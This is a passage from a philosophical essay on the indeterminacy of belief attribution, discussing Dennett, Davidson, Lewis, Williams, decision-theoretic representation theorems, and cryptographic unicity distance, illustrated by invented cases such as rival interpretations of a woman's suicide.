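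Comparing a suicide with an order for lobster seems grotesque because this measure counts both mistakes equally. With an error rate of 10 per cent, one more mistake adds about three bits to the corrections, whether Jones fails to foresee Ella's death or her dinner.

Dennett could say that this confuses how much an error matters to us with how much it tells us about Ella. When he discussed the bettors, he listed the danger of errors among the reasons someone might prefer one pattern to another. A doctor responsible for Ella has good reason to take Brown's warning seriously, just as she would a fire alarm that is often wrong, but it does not follow that Brown's account of Ella's mind is the true one.

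But there is another reason to give the suicide more weight, apart from how much is at stake. Whether Ella wants to go on living ought to affect many of her other choices, while whether she prefers steak ought to affect very few. Someone who is wrong about the first therefore seems to have misunderstood more about her. Dennett would have to answer that Jones's picture, in which she wants to live, makes as much sense of those other choices as Brown's does. We can't check this, because he doesn't describe either picture fully enough, or say what Brown and Jones disagree about apart from the suicide and the restaurant.

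Dennett did not think that an interpreter could excuse every failure. Suppose Jones insisted that Ella did not know the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and that she made this mistake because of some fantasy, which had its own peculiar cause. Dennett thought that needing such a defense showed that the claim was wrong. Jones is better off admitting one wrong prediction than complicating his interpretation to explain it away.

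### What a lasting tie requires

Some readers, Dennett expected, would say that such a tie could not last. One interpretation would eventually do better with new cases, or would turn out to follow from a larger theory that explained other things as well. He agreed that this might often happen but denied that it had to happen every time. His argument requires six conditions for a tie that lasts:

- Both schemes compress Ella's behaviour, so that each takes far fewer bits than a full record.
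- Neither scheme is more successful overall.
- The wins show no pattern that either man could use to improve his scheme.
- Neither man excuses his misses by telling ever stranger stories.
- Neither man can do without idealisation, so every interpretation of Ella leaves some of her behaviour unexplained.
- No exact hidden process generates the pattern that the two men see.

Dennett argued for part of the first condition. The brick example supports the claim that interpreting people as having beliefs and desires saves an enormous amount of work, but it does not show that two conflicting interpretations could each do this for the same person. Dennett assumed that they could, that neither would be more successful, and that there would be no useful pattern in when each one won.

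Dennett was entitled to assume a good deal, since he claimed only that there *could* be two such schemes. The invented record shows that his assumptions are numerically consistent, but two random lists could produce the same numbers. Brown's and Jones's predictions have to come from two sets of beliefs and desires, each of which portrays Ella as mostly rational, and the arithmetic does not show that any two such sets would divide their successes evenly for a lifetime.

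Dennett said that the possibility of a permanent tie was the central point of Quine's indeterminacy thesis. But Quine's two translation manuals predict all the same behaviour, so one never succeeds where the other fails. Nothing Quine said about them shows that two theories with different successes and failures could stay tied. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that Dennett should not have involved himself with Quine's thesis, because it was almost irrelevant to anything Dennett seriously cared about and defending it made him unnecessary opponents.

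A note in *True Believers* gives some reason to expect such ties to be rare. Dennett compares interpreting a person to breaking a code, an idea he took from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer the message, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both make sense, and a human life is like a very long message. This does not rule out Ella's case, because Brown's and Jones's interpretations are closely related and agree about most things. But it does suggest that the more they disagree about, the harder it will be for both to keep succeeding.

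Dennett's example for the fourth condition, the chocolates, shows that interpreters have standards and can fail to meet them. Without such standards, the tie between interpretations would be worthless, since anyone could maintain any interpretation indefinitely. The example does not show that two conflicting interpretations could both meet the standards.

The fifth condition, about idealisation, came from Quine, who called talk of beliefs and desires a "dramatic idiom". An interpreter has to treat a person as more rational than anyone is. Dennett supported this in *True Believers* by observing that people are imperfectly rational, miss things, forget things and get tired. He concluded that we can know in advance that no interpretation will work perfectly. This is a good argument that Brown and Jones will both make mistakes, but it doesn't show that different idealisations could lead them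 to make different mistakes equally often. Dennett's only support for that claim is the case of Ella itself.

Dennett argued most fully for the sixth condition. Fodor thought that we see a pattern in people's behaviour because there is an exact one in their brains, where beliefs are written as sentences in a language of thought, and that errors and accidents partly hide it. The first six dot frames came about in this way. A program with an exact rule lies behind the noise in frame A, and anyone who could read the program would find squares with perfectly straight edges. If Ella's mind is like this, either Brown or Jones may be closer to what is written there, whatever their records of prediction.

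Dennett answered with a second set of frames, made in almost the opposite way. He began with black dots scattered around five centres, dense in the middle of each cluster and gradually thinning out. He then placed a narrow window, three dots high, over the frame at random, turned every dot in it to the majority colour, and repeated this many times. Stray dots slowly disappeared and edges emerged. The result looks much like a noisy bar code, though no step specifies a bar with straight edges. An expert could tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the edges in the second kind more often fall a column too early or too late. Dennett argued that it can still be reasonable to describe both as bar code.

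He suggested that the sharp distinctions in our talk about beliefs might arise from language in a similar way. What is going on in Ella's brain may be complicated and a matter of degree, but anyone who describes it, including Ella, has to say that she wants to die or that she does not. A person's reasoning also does not need to contain the rules it follows. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics because evolution favoured wings that did, though those principles are not written down anywhere in the bird. Natural selection and learning might similarly make people behave roughly as a rational agent would, without there being any exact set of beliefs from which their behaviour departs.

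These examples show that an orderly pattern need not come from an exact hidden original, but Dennett acknowledged that they do not rule one out in human beings. He thought Fodor's theory went far beyond the evidence, but he did not claim to have refuted it. In 1981 he had even expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, provided its defenders were willing to weaken it considerably. He therefore concluded only that, in Ella's case, a lasting tie is possible if interpretation always involves idealisation and Fodor's explanation of the pattern is wrong.

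### Why Dennett went further than Davidson

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales works for interpreters who differ only in the words they use to report a person's state of mind. In Engel's example, one interpreter says Raoul believes rutabagas are fruits, and another says he believes they are vegetables. If both interpreters expect Raoul to buy, cook and talk about rutabagas in the same ways, Davidson can say they have described one state of mind in two ways.

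Dennett thought the comparison failed for Brown and Jones. Accurate Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers never lead to different predictions about whether water will freeze. But Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will be alive next week, and about which parts of her life need explaining as things she meant to do. On Brown's account, her death follows from what she believed and wanted, while Jones counts it among the few things she did that her beliefs and desires do not explain.

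Dennett saw nothing in the rest of Davidson's philosophy to stop him from accepting this, but thought Davidson would then have to stop treating indeterminacy as harmless. Davidson could still try to say that only what the two interpretations share is real. In the invented record, they share 900 predictions, 50 of them wrong, but not the prediction about Ella's death. Davidson would then have to say that, before she acted, there was no fact about whether her beliefs and desires were leading her to suicide.

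Dennett also denied that any deeper fact settled which interpretation gave Ella's real beliefs. But he thought Brown and Jones had each found a real pattern, including where they disagreed, and that an observer could choose between these conflicting patterns only on practical grounds. Engel argued that if interpretations succeed because they pick up something objective, there should be systematic connections between what they attribute to a person and what is physically going on in her. He objected that Dennett had not said what those connections were or why they would not favour one interpretation over the other.

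## Lewis on whether enough constraints leave one interpretation

Brown and Jones watch what Ella does and ignore most of the physical detail. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave his interpreter all the physical facts about Karl. He then asked how much about Karl's mind those facts leave undecided when combined with what everyone takes for granted about people.

Lewis used the interpreter only to dramatise the problem, and could have done without one. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anybody could find out what Karl believes. For this reason Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, separates him from Dennett and Davidson, who on Byrne's reading hold that a person's beliefs are exactly those an ideal interpreter would attribute to her. Lewis presupposed only that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant, and that where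 the physical facts leave these things undecided, nothing else decides them. Quine would have agreed, except that he counted only facts about behaviour. Chalmers (2025) asks Lewis's question about AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Lewis's six principles

Lewis's interpreter has to produce three lists: Karl's beliefs and desires expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires expressed in Karl's language, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Six principles govern how the lists must fit the physical facts and one another.

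- **Charity.** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, though he need not agree with us. There should be some common method of learning that would lead from our experience to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's experience to roughly his. Similarly, some common set of basic values should lead to roughly our desires and roughly his.
- **Rationalization.** Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as high an expected value, by his own beliefs and desires at that moment, as anything else he could have done.
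- **Truthfulness.** Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truly. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is a lion, believes there is one when he hears it, and thinks that other speakers do the same.
- **Generativity.** A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- **Manifestation.** Karl's beliefs normally show in what he could be brought to say, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
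- **The triangle.** Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bare movement. The evidence includes the path Karl's fingers follow, but not that he signs a cheque, because describing the movement as signing already attributes an intention to him.

Lewis thought these principles had authority because they came from common sense. On his view, our concepts of belief and desire belong to a theory made up of platitudes about people, and a system of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to that theory. He thought that if we added an esoteric scientific finding, the theory would no longer be about belief and desire as we ordinarily understand them. He accepted decision theory because he took it to state systematically what everyone already knows about choice.

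Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using Charity and Rationalization and treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then to work out what Karl's sentences mean. Davidson had started from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis suspected that the problem of interpreting a speaker from those sentences might be severely indeterminate by itself, even if the full problem had a fairly determinate solution. If he was right, some of the indeterminacy that Davidson tolerated came from leaving constraints out. The order of work made no difference to whether the full set of constraints left one interpretation, since an interpreter with unlimited powers could try every complete solution and keep those that fit.

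### An argument or a statement of faith?

Lewis conceded two sorts of indeterminacy. He agreed with Quine that the meanings of whole sentences do not determine what the words in them refer to. He also accepted that if no solution fits all the principles perfectly, different ways of balancing them may produce different compromises. One of his examples was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. An interpreter might say that the thief wants the goods, which explains the theft, or that he wants to stop stealing, which explains his remorse, but neither desire explains everything he does.

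Lewis then asked whether two solutions could fit every principle perfectly and still disagree. He knew of no convincing example, and he wrote that anyone who proved it could happen would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He exempted only differences in how the interpretations treat the parts of sentences, so even a small disagreement about one of Karl's beliefs would show that a constraint was missing. This is a stronger claim than the one the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, which is that perfect interpretations could not differ radically.

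Lewis rightly called this a credo. He did not argue that his six principles were enough, and he said he might well have overlooked important ones. Also, no counterexample could refute someone who treats every counterexample as evidence of a missing principle.

Lewis did have a reason for thinking that enough constraints would leave only one interpretation. Suppose a linguist writes down rules of English grammar that turn out to permit "cat the sat". We would conclude that the linguist had left out a rule, not that English allows it, because we can hear that the sentence is wrong. We could reason in the same way if Lewis's principles permitted an interpretation of Karl that struck everyone as absurd. Our certainty that Karl isn't like that would have to draw on something we know about people that is missing from Lewis's list of principles.

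But this reasoning works only when one interpretation is clearly wrong. Most people would immediately reject the idea that Karl secretly wants his dinner to be a prime number of miles from the moon, but neither of the two friends' accounts of Marta sounds absurd. When both interpretations are sensible, Lewis offers no comparable reason to think that a further principle must exist, so believing in one is mostly a matter of faith.

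### Emeralds and natural properties

By itself, the principle of Rationalization permits many absurd interpretations. Suppose Karl buys his wife an emerald ring because she likes green. To adapt a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, something is "grue" if it is green and somebody sees it at some time, or if it is blue and nobody ever sees it. A perverse interpreter says that Karl believes emeralds are grue and wants his wife to have a grue ring. Suppose also that a ring of the right colour is worth 10 to Karl, the money he pays for it is worth 5 to him, and he is 95 per cent sure that an emerald has the right colour. The ring's expected value is 9.5, so he buys it, and the calculation is the same whether the right colour is green or grue.

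The two interpretations differ over emeralds that nobody will ever see. On the ordinary one, Karl thinks they are green, and on the perverse one he thinks they are blue. He can never act on the difference, because somebody sees every emerald he deals with. Asking him does not help either, because he will say that unseen emeralds are green, and the perverse interpreter will reply that by "green" Karl means grue.

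Charity tells us to credit Karl with a way of learning like our own, which seems to exclude this interpretation, because we do not expect unseen emeralds to be blue. But a perverse interpreter could say that our own beliefs are about grue too, since all the emeralds we have seen were grue as well as green. Something has to make it the case that our beliefs are about green.

Lewis answered this in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), and *Putnam's Paradox* refers readers to that paper for the solution. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, in that the things that share them really resemble one another. Two green emeralds match in colour, but two grue emeralds may not, since a green one that someone has seen and a blue one that nobody will see are both grue. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it credits people with beliefs and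 desires about the more natural properties. This is only a presumption, so someone who has just read a definition of "grue" can still have thoughts about grue things, because something in her history then supports attributing those thoughts to her.

Lewis said that the contents of a person's attitudes settle how to interpret her language. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, found that this complicates the view philosophers often attribute to Lewis, that naturalness constrains the meanings of words. If attitudes are interpreted first, naturalness has to constrain the contents of Karl's beliefs and desires before anyone interprets his words.

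Naturalness does nothing for Marta's friends. Wanting to leave home is no more gerrymandered than wanting to stay.

### Williams and the bubble

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams keeps Lewis's general approach but uses a more demanding standard of rationality. In a symposium on the book, Adam Pautz illustrates the approach with an example in which we travel back in time and interpret Sally, an ancestor who has no language. Williams lets the interpreter start with the contents of Sally's perceptions and what she is trying to do when she acts. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act.

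If being rational only meant having consistent beliefs and choosing the option with the highest expected value, too many interpretations would make an agent rational. Williams (2016), in *Representational scepticism*, called this the bubble puzzle. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) describes a bubble interpretation as one that gives the agent very little confidence that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings, and no interest in whether it does.

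Suppose Sally leaves food on a path each evening for her brother, who lives beyond the hill. We would ordinarily say that she thinks he will fetch it and wants him to eat. On a bubble interpretation, she wants the food to be lying on the path and has practically no belief in a brother beyond the hill. On both interpretations, she sees the same things and makes the same movements for the same immediate purpose, because perception and bodily action concern what is close by, and she may also be perfectly consistent. So even an interpreter who is given the contents of her perceptions and actions cannot use consistency alone to show that she has thoughts about the wider world.

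Williams answered that a rational person also responds well to reasons. Sally has watched people walk over the hill and come back, which is good evidence that the ground continues on the other side. If she believed in the bubble, she would be consistent but unreasonable, so the ordinary interpretation is correct. The same answer applies to emeralds, because it is unreasonable to expect the unseen ones to be blue. However, Williams has to assume that there are truths about what is reasonable before there are any truths about what people believe.

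Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite Hattiangadi's argument that Williams's account still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. Pautz is sympathetic to the approach for some basic beliefs and desires, but raised three worries about Williams's version and suggested a modified one. In a doctoral thesis that builds partly on Williams, Siantonas (2023) proposed that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things.

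A reasonable mistake does not make Sally any less responsive to reasons, but it is not knowledge. So if her evidence misled her, Williams's and Siantonas's standards might favour different interpretations, and we would have to decide which standard was right. Lewis expected further constraints to narrow the choice of interpretation, but he did not consider that philosophers might propose several plausible constraints that narrow it in different ways.

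### How much choices reveal

Lewis relied on decision theory to make the principle of Rationalization precise. Decision theory includes representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign her probabilities and values on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. An interpreter might hope to infer her preferences from her choices and then calculate her beliefs and desires, but this works only if exactly one assignment fits her preferences.

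Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that people weigh options by expected value. To see how, take the woman who thinks rain likely (*p* = 0.8), mildly dislikes getting wet (*v* = 2) and finds an umbrella a nuisance (*c* = 1). Replace her probability *p* with

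*b* = 9*p* + 1,

so that 1 stands for no confidence at all and 10 for certainty. Her *b* for rain is 8.2. Now suppose that she takes an umbrella when (*b* − 1) × *v* is greater than 9*c*. Since 7.2 × 2 is 14.4, she takes one, and she will always choose as she did before. But her *b* for rain and her *b* for no rain, 8.2 and 2.8, add up to 11, although certainty is only 10. Probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to certainty, so *b* is not a probability.

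This example need not trouble Davidson, because the rule converts *p* into *b* and back without loss, and she ranks things in the same order of likelihood on both scales. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, Edward Elliott considers how someone who believes in real degrees of belief should respond to such alternatives. He defends a "structural" realism, roughly the view that what is real is the structure the numbers capture, and contrasts it with Zynda's weaker realism.

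The theory Lewis himself used provides a more troublesome example. Richard Jeffrey devised this theory, and Ethan Bolker proved the theorem for it. Jeffrey's theory treats preferences as attitudes to news, and gives the value 0 to news that tells the person nothing. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are the only candidates for a post in Karla's office. Here are two interpretations of Karla.

| Who gets the post | First: probability | First: value | Second: probability | Second: value |
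|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.5 | −2 | 0.3 | −3.33 |

We get the second interpretation from the first by multiplying each outcome's probability by 1 + 0.2*v*, where *v* is the outcome's value on the first interpretation, and dividing that value by the same factor. The product of probability and value stays the same for each outcome, at 1 for Ann, 0 for Ben and −1 for Cal.

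Karla's preferences do not change either. The value of learning that one of two people has the post is the sum of their products divided by the sum of their probabilities. Learning that it is Ann or Ben has the value 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 on the first interpretation and 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, on the second. Both interpretations rank the possible news in the same order: Ann is best, then Ann or Ben, then Ben, then Ben or Cal, then Cal. But on the first interpretation Karla thinks Cal is the most likely to be appointed and Ann the least likely, while on the second she thinks Ann is the most likely. No change of scale accounts for this disagreement about what she expects to happen.

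We could offer her a choice between a hundred pounds if Ann gets the post and a hundred pounds if Ben does. If she prefers the bet on Ben, that seems to favour the first interpretation. But a defender of the second can say that the money would be worth less to her if Ann had the post.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this is a general problem for anyone who wants to derive beliefs from choices. In their example, one proposition is that Karla will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December 2020, and the other replaces London with Copenhagen. Surely, they say, there may be a fact about which she thinks more likely, but preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's conditions do not reveal it. Davidson's interpreter has the same problem. If one interpretation has Karla give one sentence a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and a rival interpretation reverses them, then it is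 unsettled which sentence she holds true, which was supposed to be the interpreter's evidence.

The problem would disappear if Karla's desires had no limit, so that for any prospect there was another she preferred. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such desires, and doubt even more that having beliefs requires them. They consider three other remedies and find that each makes the theorem useless to the interpreter.

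The statistician Leonard Savage obtained unique probabilities by demanding more of a person's preferences, which had to cover acts that would have the same consequence whatever happened. Gaifman and Liu's version needs only two such acts, but even then Karla must be able to do something that would turn out the same whether a meteorite killed everyone soon or humanity lasted another 200,000 years. Nobody has a real choice like that, so the theorem does not apply to real people.

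James Joyce started with a person's preferences and facts about which propositions she thinks more likely. This secures a unique answer, but the interpreter was trying to discover those facts in the first place. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that if there is chicken there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no choice between dinners would show which conditional she prefers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson acknowledge that these theorems were not devised for radical interpretation.

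A defender of Lewis can answer that he never relied on choices alone. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott argues that Lewis was right to think that a person's choices and sensory evidence always leave her beliefs and desires underdetermined, and that theorems like Savage's do not show otherwise. On this view, the two interpretations of Karla show why Rationalization has to be combined with the other principles. If everything she has heard in the office suggests that Cal will get the post, Charity favours the interpretation on which she expects him to get it.

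Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter cannot apply Charity until he knows what Karla's evidence means to her and what she believed before she had it. That would be a serious objection if he had to work step by step, but Lewis allowed him to try out complete interpretations, each with its own account of her evidence and earlier beliefs, and to ask which best satisfies all the principles together. Nobody has shown that only one interpretation would be best. Our ordinary standards of reasonableness count against an interpretation on which Karla ignores what she has heard, but they hardly settle whether she should be 50 or 55 per cent confident about Cal.

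### Brown and Jones under Lewis's principles

All these interpretations, from the grue emeralds to the office appointment, predict the same behavior. Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will kill herself, so Lewis's principles apply to them differently. His interpreter knows Ella's entire physical history, including her death, so he does not have to predict it. But whichever account he adopts, some of her choices remain unexplained, including her suicide if he adopts Jones's.

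Neither Brown's nor Jones's account of Ella is a perfect solution, and Lewis's credo was only about perfect solutions. Her case, like the compulsive thief's, calls for a compromise, and Lewis had already granted that compromises could be indeterminate. In 1983 he confirmed that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best and conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. So if the two accounts of Ella tied by all of Lewis's principles, he would have agreed with Dennett that there was no fact about which was right. Lewis and Dennett differ over how likely such a tie is.

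Lewis's principles do make radical indeterminacy less likely. Since he let beliefs and desires change over time, Jones could revise his account after Ella's death and say that she came to want to die that afternoon. Charity would then require something in her life to have caused the change. The revised account would be worse than Brown's if nothing had, and if something had, Jones's view of how she died would now be close to Brown's.

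In 1983 Lewis raised the standard further. He decided that it was a mistake to interpret Karl in isolation, and that the right interpretation is the one Karl receives from the best scheme for his whole kind, which assigns attitudes to people on the basis of their physical states. Lewis compared this to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. If a hardware state stores a particular number in register 17 in these machines generally, it does so in a defective one too, even if the state no longer has its usual effects there. In the same way, Ella wants to die if she is in the state that counts as wanting to die under the best scheme for human beings, however well or badly this explains the rest of her behavior.

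Brown and Jones compared their records on Ella alone. Under Lewis's revised principle, each would need a scheme that works for people in general. The two schemes would have to fit everyone equally well, including what people would have done in other circumstances, while still disagreeing about Ella. Dennett described no such case. But Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind a person belongs to for this purpose, and that a different choice of kind could yield different attitudes. He also allowed that human beings might differ so much in their hardware that Karl's kind contained only Karl. If the same were true of Ella, other people would no longer be relevant, and Brown and Jones would again be comparing their schemes on her alone.

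## Whether more behaviour breaks the tie

Brown and Jones could try to settle their disagreement by watching Ella for longer. If one scheme is better, its advantage should show as new cases come in. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepted that this might often happen and denied only that it always must, but he did not say how long it might take.

### How fast a better scheme pulls ahead

When Brown and Jones make the same prediction, they succeed or fail together, so only their disagreements can separate them. Suppose that each disagreement is between two options and that Brown wins a fraction *w* of them. After *m* disagreements, his expected lead over Jones is

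(2*w* − 1) × *m*,

and luck will typically move the lead by about √*m* in either direction. If he wins 55 per cent, he can expect to be 10 ahead after 100 disagreements, but two equally good forecasters could easily end up 10 apart by luck. After 900 disagreements he can expect to be 90 ahead, and luck would typically account for only about 30.

Evidence therefore accumulates at the rate of the average difference between the two men's scores. The same holds for finer scoring, such as giving extra credit for a confident success and a larger penalty for a confident failure. A tie can last only if the average difference is zero, or too small to distinguish from luck for as long as anyone keeps watching.

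Suppose the men disagree on 10 per cent of occasions, and Brown is right 90.5 per cent of the time and Jones 89.5. With this one-point gap, Brown wins 55 per cent of the disagreements. A statistician testing whether he is really better would usually accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and would want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. She needs about

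((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*w* × (1 − *w*))) ÷ (*w* − 0.5))²

disagreements, where the constants 0.98 and 0.84 come from those two percentages. With *w* at 0.55, the answer is about 780. Since the men disagree only once in ten occasions, she has to wait for about 7,800 occasions.

The wait depends heavily on the size of the gap. The last column below assumes the men can test themselves on twenty of Ella's choices a day.

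| Gap in accuracy | Disagreements Brown wins | Disagreements needed | Occasions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 75% | 29 | 290 | 2 weeks |
| 1 point | 55% | 780 | 7,800 | 13 months |
| 0.1 point | 50.5% | 78,500 | 785,000 | 107 years |

The real waits would probably be longer. The calculation treats Ella's choices as independent, but if she eats fish every Friday, fifty Fridays are closer to one test than to fifty. She also changes, so a scheme that suits her at twenty may be out of date when she is fifty, and the men would then have to start counting again. The objection that one scheme must eventually win is therefore right when the gap between the schemes is large, but Ella could die before her choices settle a small one.

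A tie that lasts only because Ella dies too soon is not yet a case of indeterminacy. If Brown's scheme would correctly predict one more choice in a thousand, it is the better predictor, even though nobody will ever find out. If what a person believes depends on the most predictive interpretation of her, as Dennett held, Brown would then seem to be right about Ella. But one extra success in a thousand, perhaps over a restaurant order, seems far too little to make it true that she wanted to die. Dennett would do better to say that two interpretations are tied when the difference between them is small enough, though he would then have to say how small.

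Even a clear lead might leave the crucial case almost as open as before. Suppose Brown has been right in 55 per cent of his disagreements with Jones. If they then disagreed about whether Ella would kill herself, an observer who knew only Brown's record should give him a 55 per cent chance of being right. His lead would be better evidence if it came from choices that bear on whether Ella wants to live, such as whether she renews a lease or books a holiday. But then his successes would have a pattern, and Jones could learn from it.

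### Pooling the two forecasts

Dennett required that the wins show no pattern that either man could use to improve his scheme. In the invented record of 1,000 choices, however, each man could learn from the other's forecasts. Brown is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but 94 per cent of the time when Jones agrees with him (850 of 900 choices) and only half the time when Jones disagrees. Brown could therefore set better odds if he knew Jones's forecasts.

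Suppose a bookmaker hears both men's forecasts and has no theory of her own. On the 900 choices where the men agree, she follows them and expects to be wrong about 5.6 per cent of the time. On the 100 where they disagree, she offers even odds. To reproduce Ella's record, she needs about 279 bits of corrections for the agreed choices and one bit for each disputed choice, or 379 bits in all, while either man alone needs 469. But she also has to state both schemes, which takes 200 bits instead of 100, so after 1,000 choices her total is 579 bits against 569 for each man. She saves about 0.09 bits per choice, so after about 1,100 choices her description of Ella's behaviour becomes shorter than either man's. This might happen sooner, since the two schemes have a lot in common and she has to state the common part only once.

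The bookmaker can only guess when the men disagree, so she gets about 900 of Ella's choices right, the same as each of them. Her advantage is that she knows when to be doubtful, while each man still claims to be 90 per cent sure in cases where he is right half the time. Statisticians have a more systematic way to handle such disagreements. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a 2023 method that finds the cases where two models disagree substantially and moves their predictions closer together there.

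On Dennett's definition, the bookmaker has found a real pattern, and eventually a more compact one than Brown's or Jones's. If what Ella wants depends on the best interpretation of her, and the bookmaker's forecasts count as an interpretation, then Brown's and Jones's interpretations are no longer tied for best, because the bookmaker's is better than both.

But it is doubtful that the bookmaker's forecasts count as an interpretation, because she has not worked out any beliefs or desires to attribute to Ella. She can borrow the men's attributions where they agree, but about the suicide she has only even odds. She could try to turn these into an attribution by saying that Ella is torn and half wants to die. But people who are torn tend to behave in recognisable ways, such as making plans and cancelling them, or telling a sister one thing and a doctor another. If Ella did such things, a third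 interpreter who took her to be torn might predict them better than either man, and would then have a better interpretation. If Ella did not, "half wants to die" would describe the bookmaker's uncertainty and not Ella's state of mind.

The bookmaker also cannot say that each man has a 50 per cent chance of being right about what Ella wants, because that would assume that one of them is right, which Dennett denies. The bookmaker can consistently offer even odds on what Ella will do, because there will eventually be a fact about that.

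Dennett's tie therefore remains after Brown and Jones pool their records, but it becomes less dramatic, because neither should now be confident about the suicide. Brown can still say that, according to his scheme, Ella wants to die, but he has to add that his scheme is wrong half the time when Jones disagrees with him.

### Ciphers and crosswords

The bookmaker needs two good schemes to pool, but Dennett thought that for human beings there would hardly ever be two that differed radically. In a passage from *Intuition Pumps*, reproduced in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he stated a "cryptographer's maxim" that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only one. He allowed for exceptions, such as a crossword with two solutions. He concluded that puzzles usually have one solution because their constraints are very powerful, not because a second solution is impossible.

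A four-cell crossword shows how an exception can arise. The clue for both words that begin in the top left cell is "preposition", and the clue for the other two words is "symbol of a chemical element". The rows can be ON and FE, which makes the columns OF and NE, or they can be OF and NE, which makes the columns ON and FE. Both grids fit every clue. But if the clue for the bottom row were "symbol of a metal", only the grid with FE in that row would fit, since iron is a metal and neon is a gas.

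The comparison between minds and ciphers comes from McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he proposed judging a whole set of attributed beliefs by several standards at once. For example, the beliefs should be as consistent as possible, they should change sensibly as information comes in, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. He did not expect two different sets to pass, just as codebreakers almost never find two solutions to a cryptogram unless it is very short.

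McCarthy also argued that radically different attributions are rarely equally good, because if they often were, we would notice ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could not resolve. But we might not notice them, because Marta's friends, for example, have known her for twenty years without tracking how well they predict her, and each can put his failed predictions down to noise. For cases where several sets of beliefs pass the test, McCarthy proposed that a system believes something only if every reasonably good set includes it. On that rule, if Brown's and Jones's schemes are both reasonably good, we cannot attribute to Ella either a wish to die or a wish to live.

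In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) wrote that artifacts with two interpretations are rare and arise only when a problem has some symmetry. The four-cell crossword has such a symmetry, because each of its two solutions is the other reflected across a diagonal. McCarthy was impatient with philosophers who imagined a chemistry book that was also a novel in another language, which he thought about as probable as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose.

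He based this on the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had calculated how long a coded message must be before a second solution becomes unlikely. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. There are about 2 to the power 88.4 ways of doing this, so it takes 88.4 bits to specify the one the sender used. English also contains a great deal of redundancy, about 3.2 bits per letter, because most strings of letters make no sense. If a wrong key turns the message into random letters, the expected number of wrong keys that nevertheless produce sensible English from a message of *r* letters is about

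2^(88.4 − 3.2*r*).

For 20 letters this is about 22 million. For 40 letters it is less than one in 800 billion. It equals 1 when *r* is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters, a length cryptographers call the unicity distance. Pommerening cautions in *Theoretical Security* that the derivation is rough for very short messages. For a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, the formula gives 1.5 letters, although an example had led him to expect about 5.

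McCarthy also gave Dennett two short cryptograms, each with a second solution that he said made equal sense, and left Dennett to find it. One encodes the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit", which means that the prisoner is dead and said nothing. The letter *m* occurs only once in the sentence and *f* never occurs, so a codebreaker could read *f* for *m* and get "Le prisonnier est fort", which means that the prisoner is strong. The two readings differ in only one letter but disagree about whether the prisoner is alive. The sentence has 30 letters, slightly more than the unicity distance for English.

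The formula does not allow for this kind of case, because a key that is wrong about one rare letter doesn't turn the message into random letters. We also can't use it to estimate how likely Brown and Jones are to stay tied, since their schemes are closely related too. More text would probably settle what happened to the prisoner, because if the disputed symbol appeared in another word, *m* and *f* would be unlikely to make equally good sense there.

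Noise weakens this check. A codebreaker who knows that the message contains no mistakes can reject a key as soon as it turns one word into nonsense. If a tenth of the letters may be misprints, she can keep the key and call the nonsense a misprint. Allowing for misprints at that rate uses up about 0.9 of the 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, which raises the unicity distance from 28 letters to 39. If half the letters may be misprints, no redundancy is left, and no message is long enough to rule out unrelated solutions. Interpreters of people are worse off than this codebreaker, because they have to estimate the amount of noise while they interpret, and nobody knows how much redundancy a person's behaviour contains.

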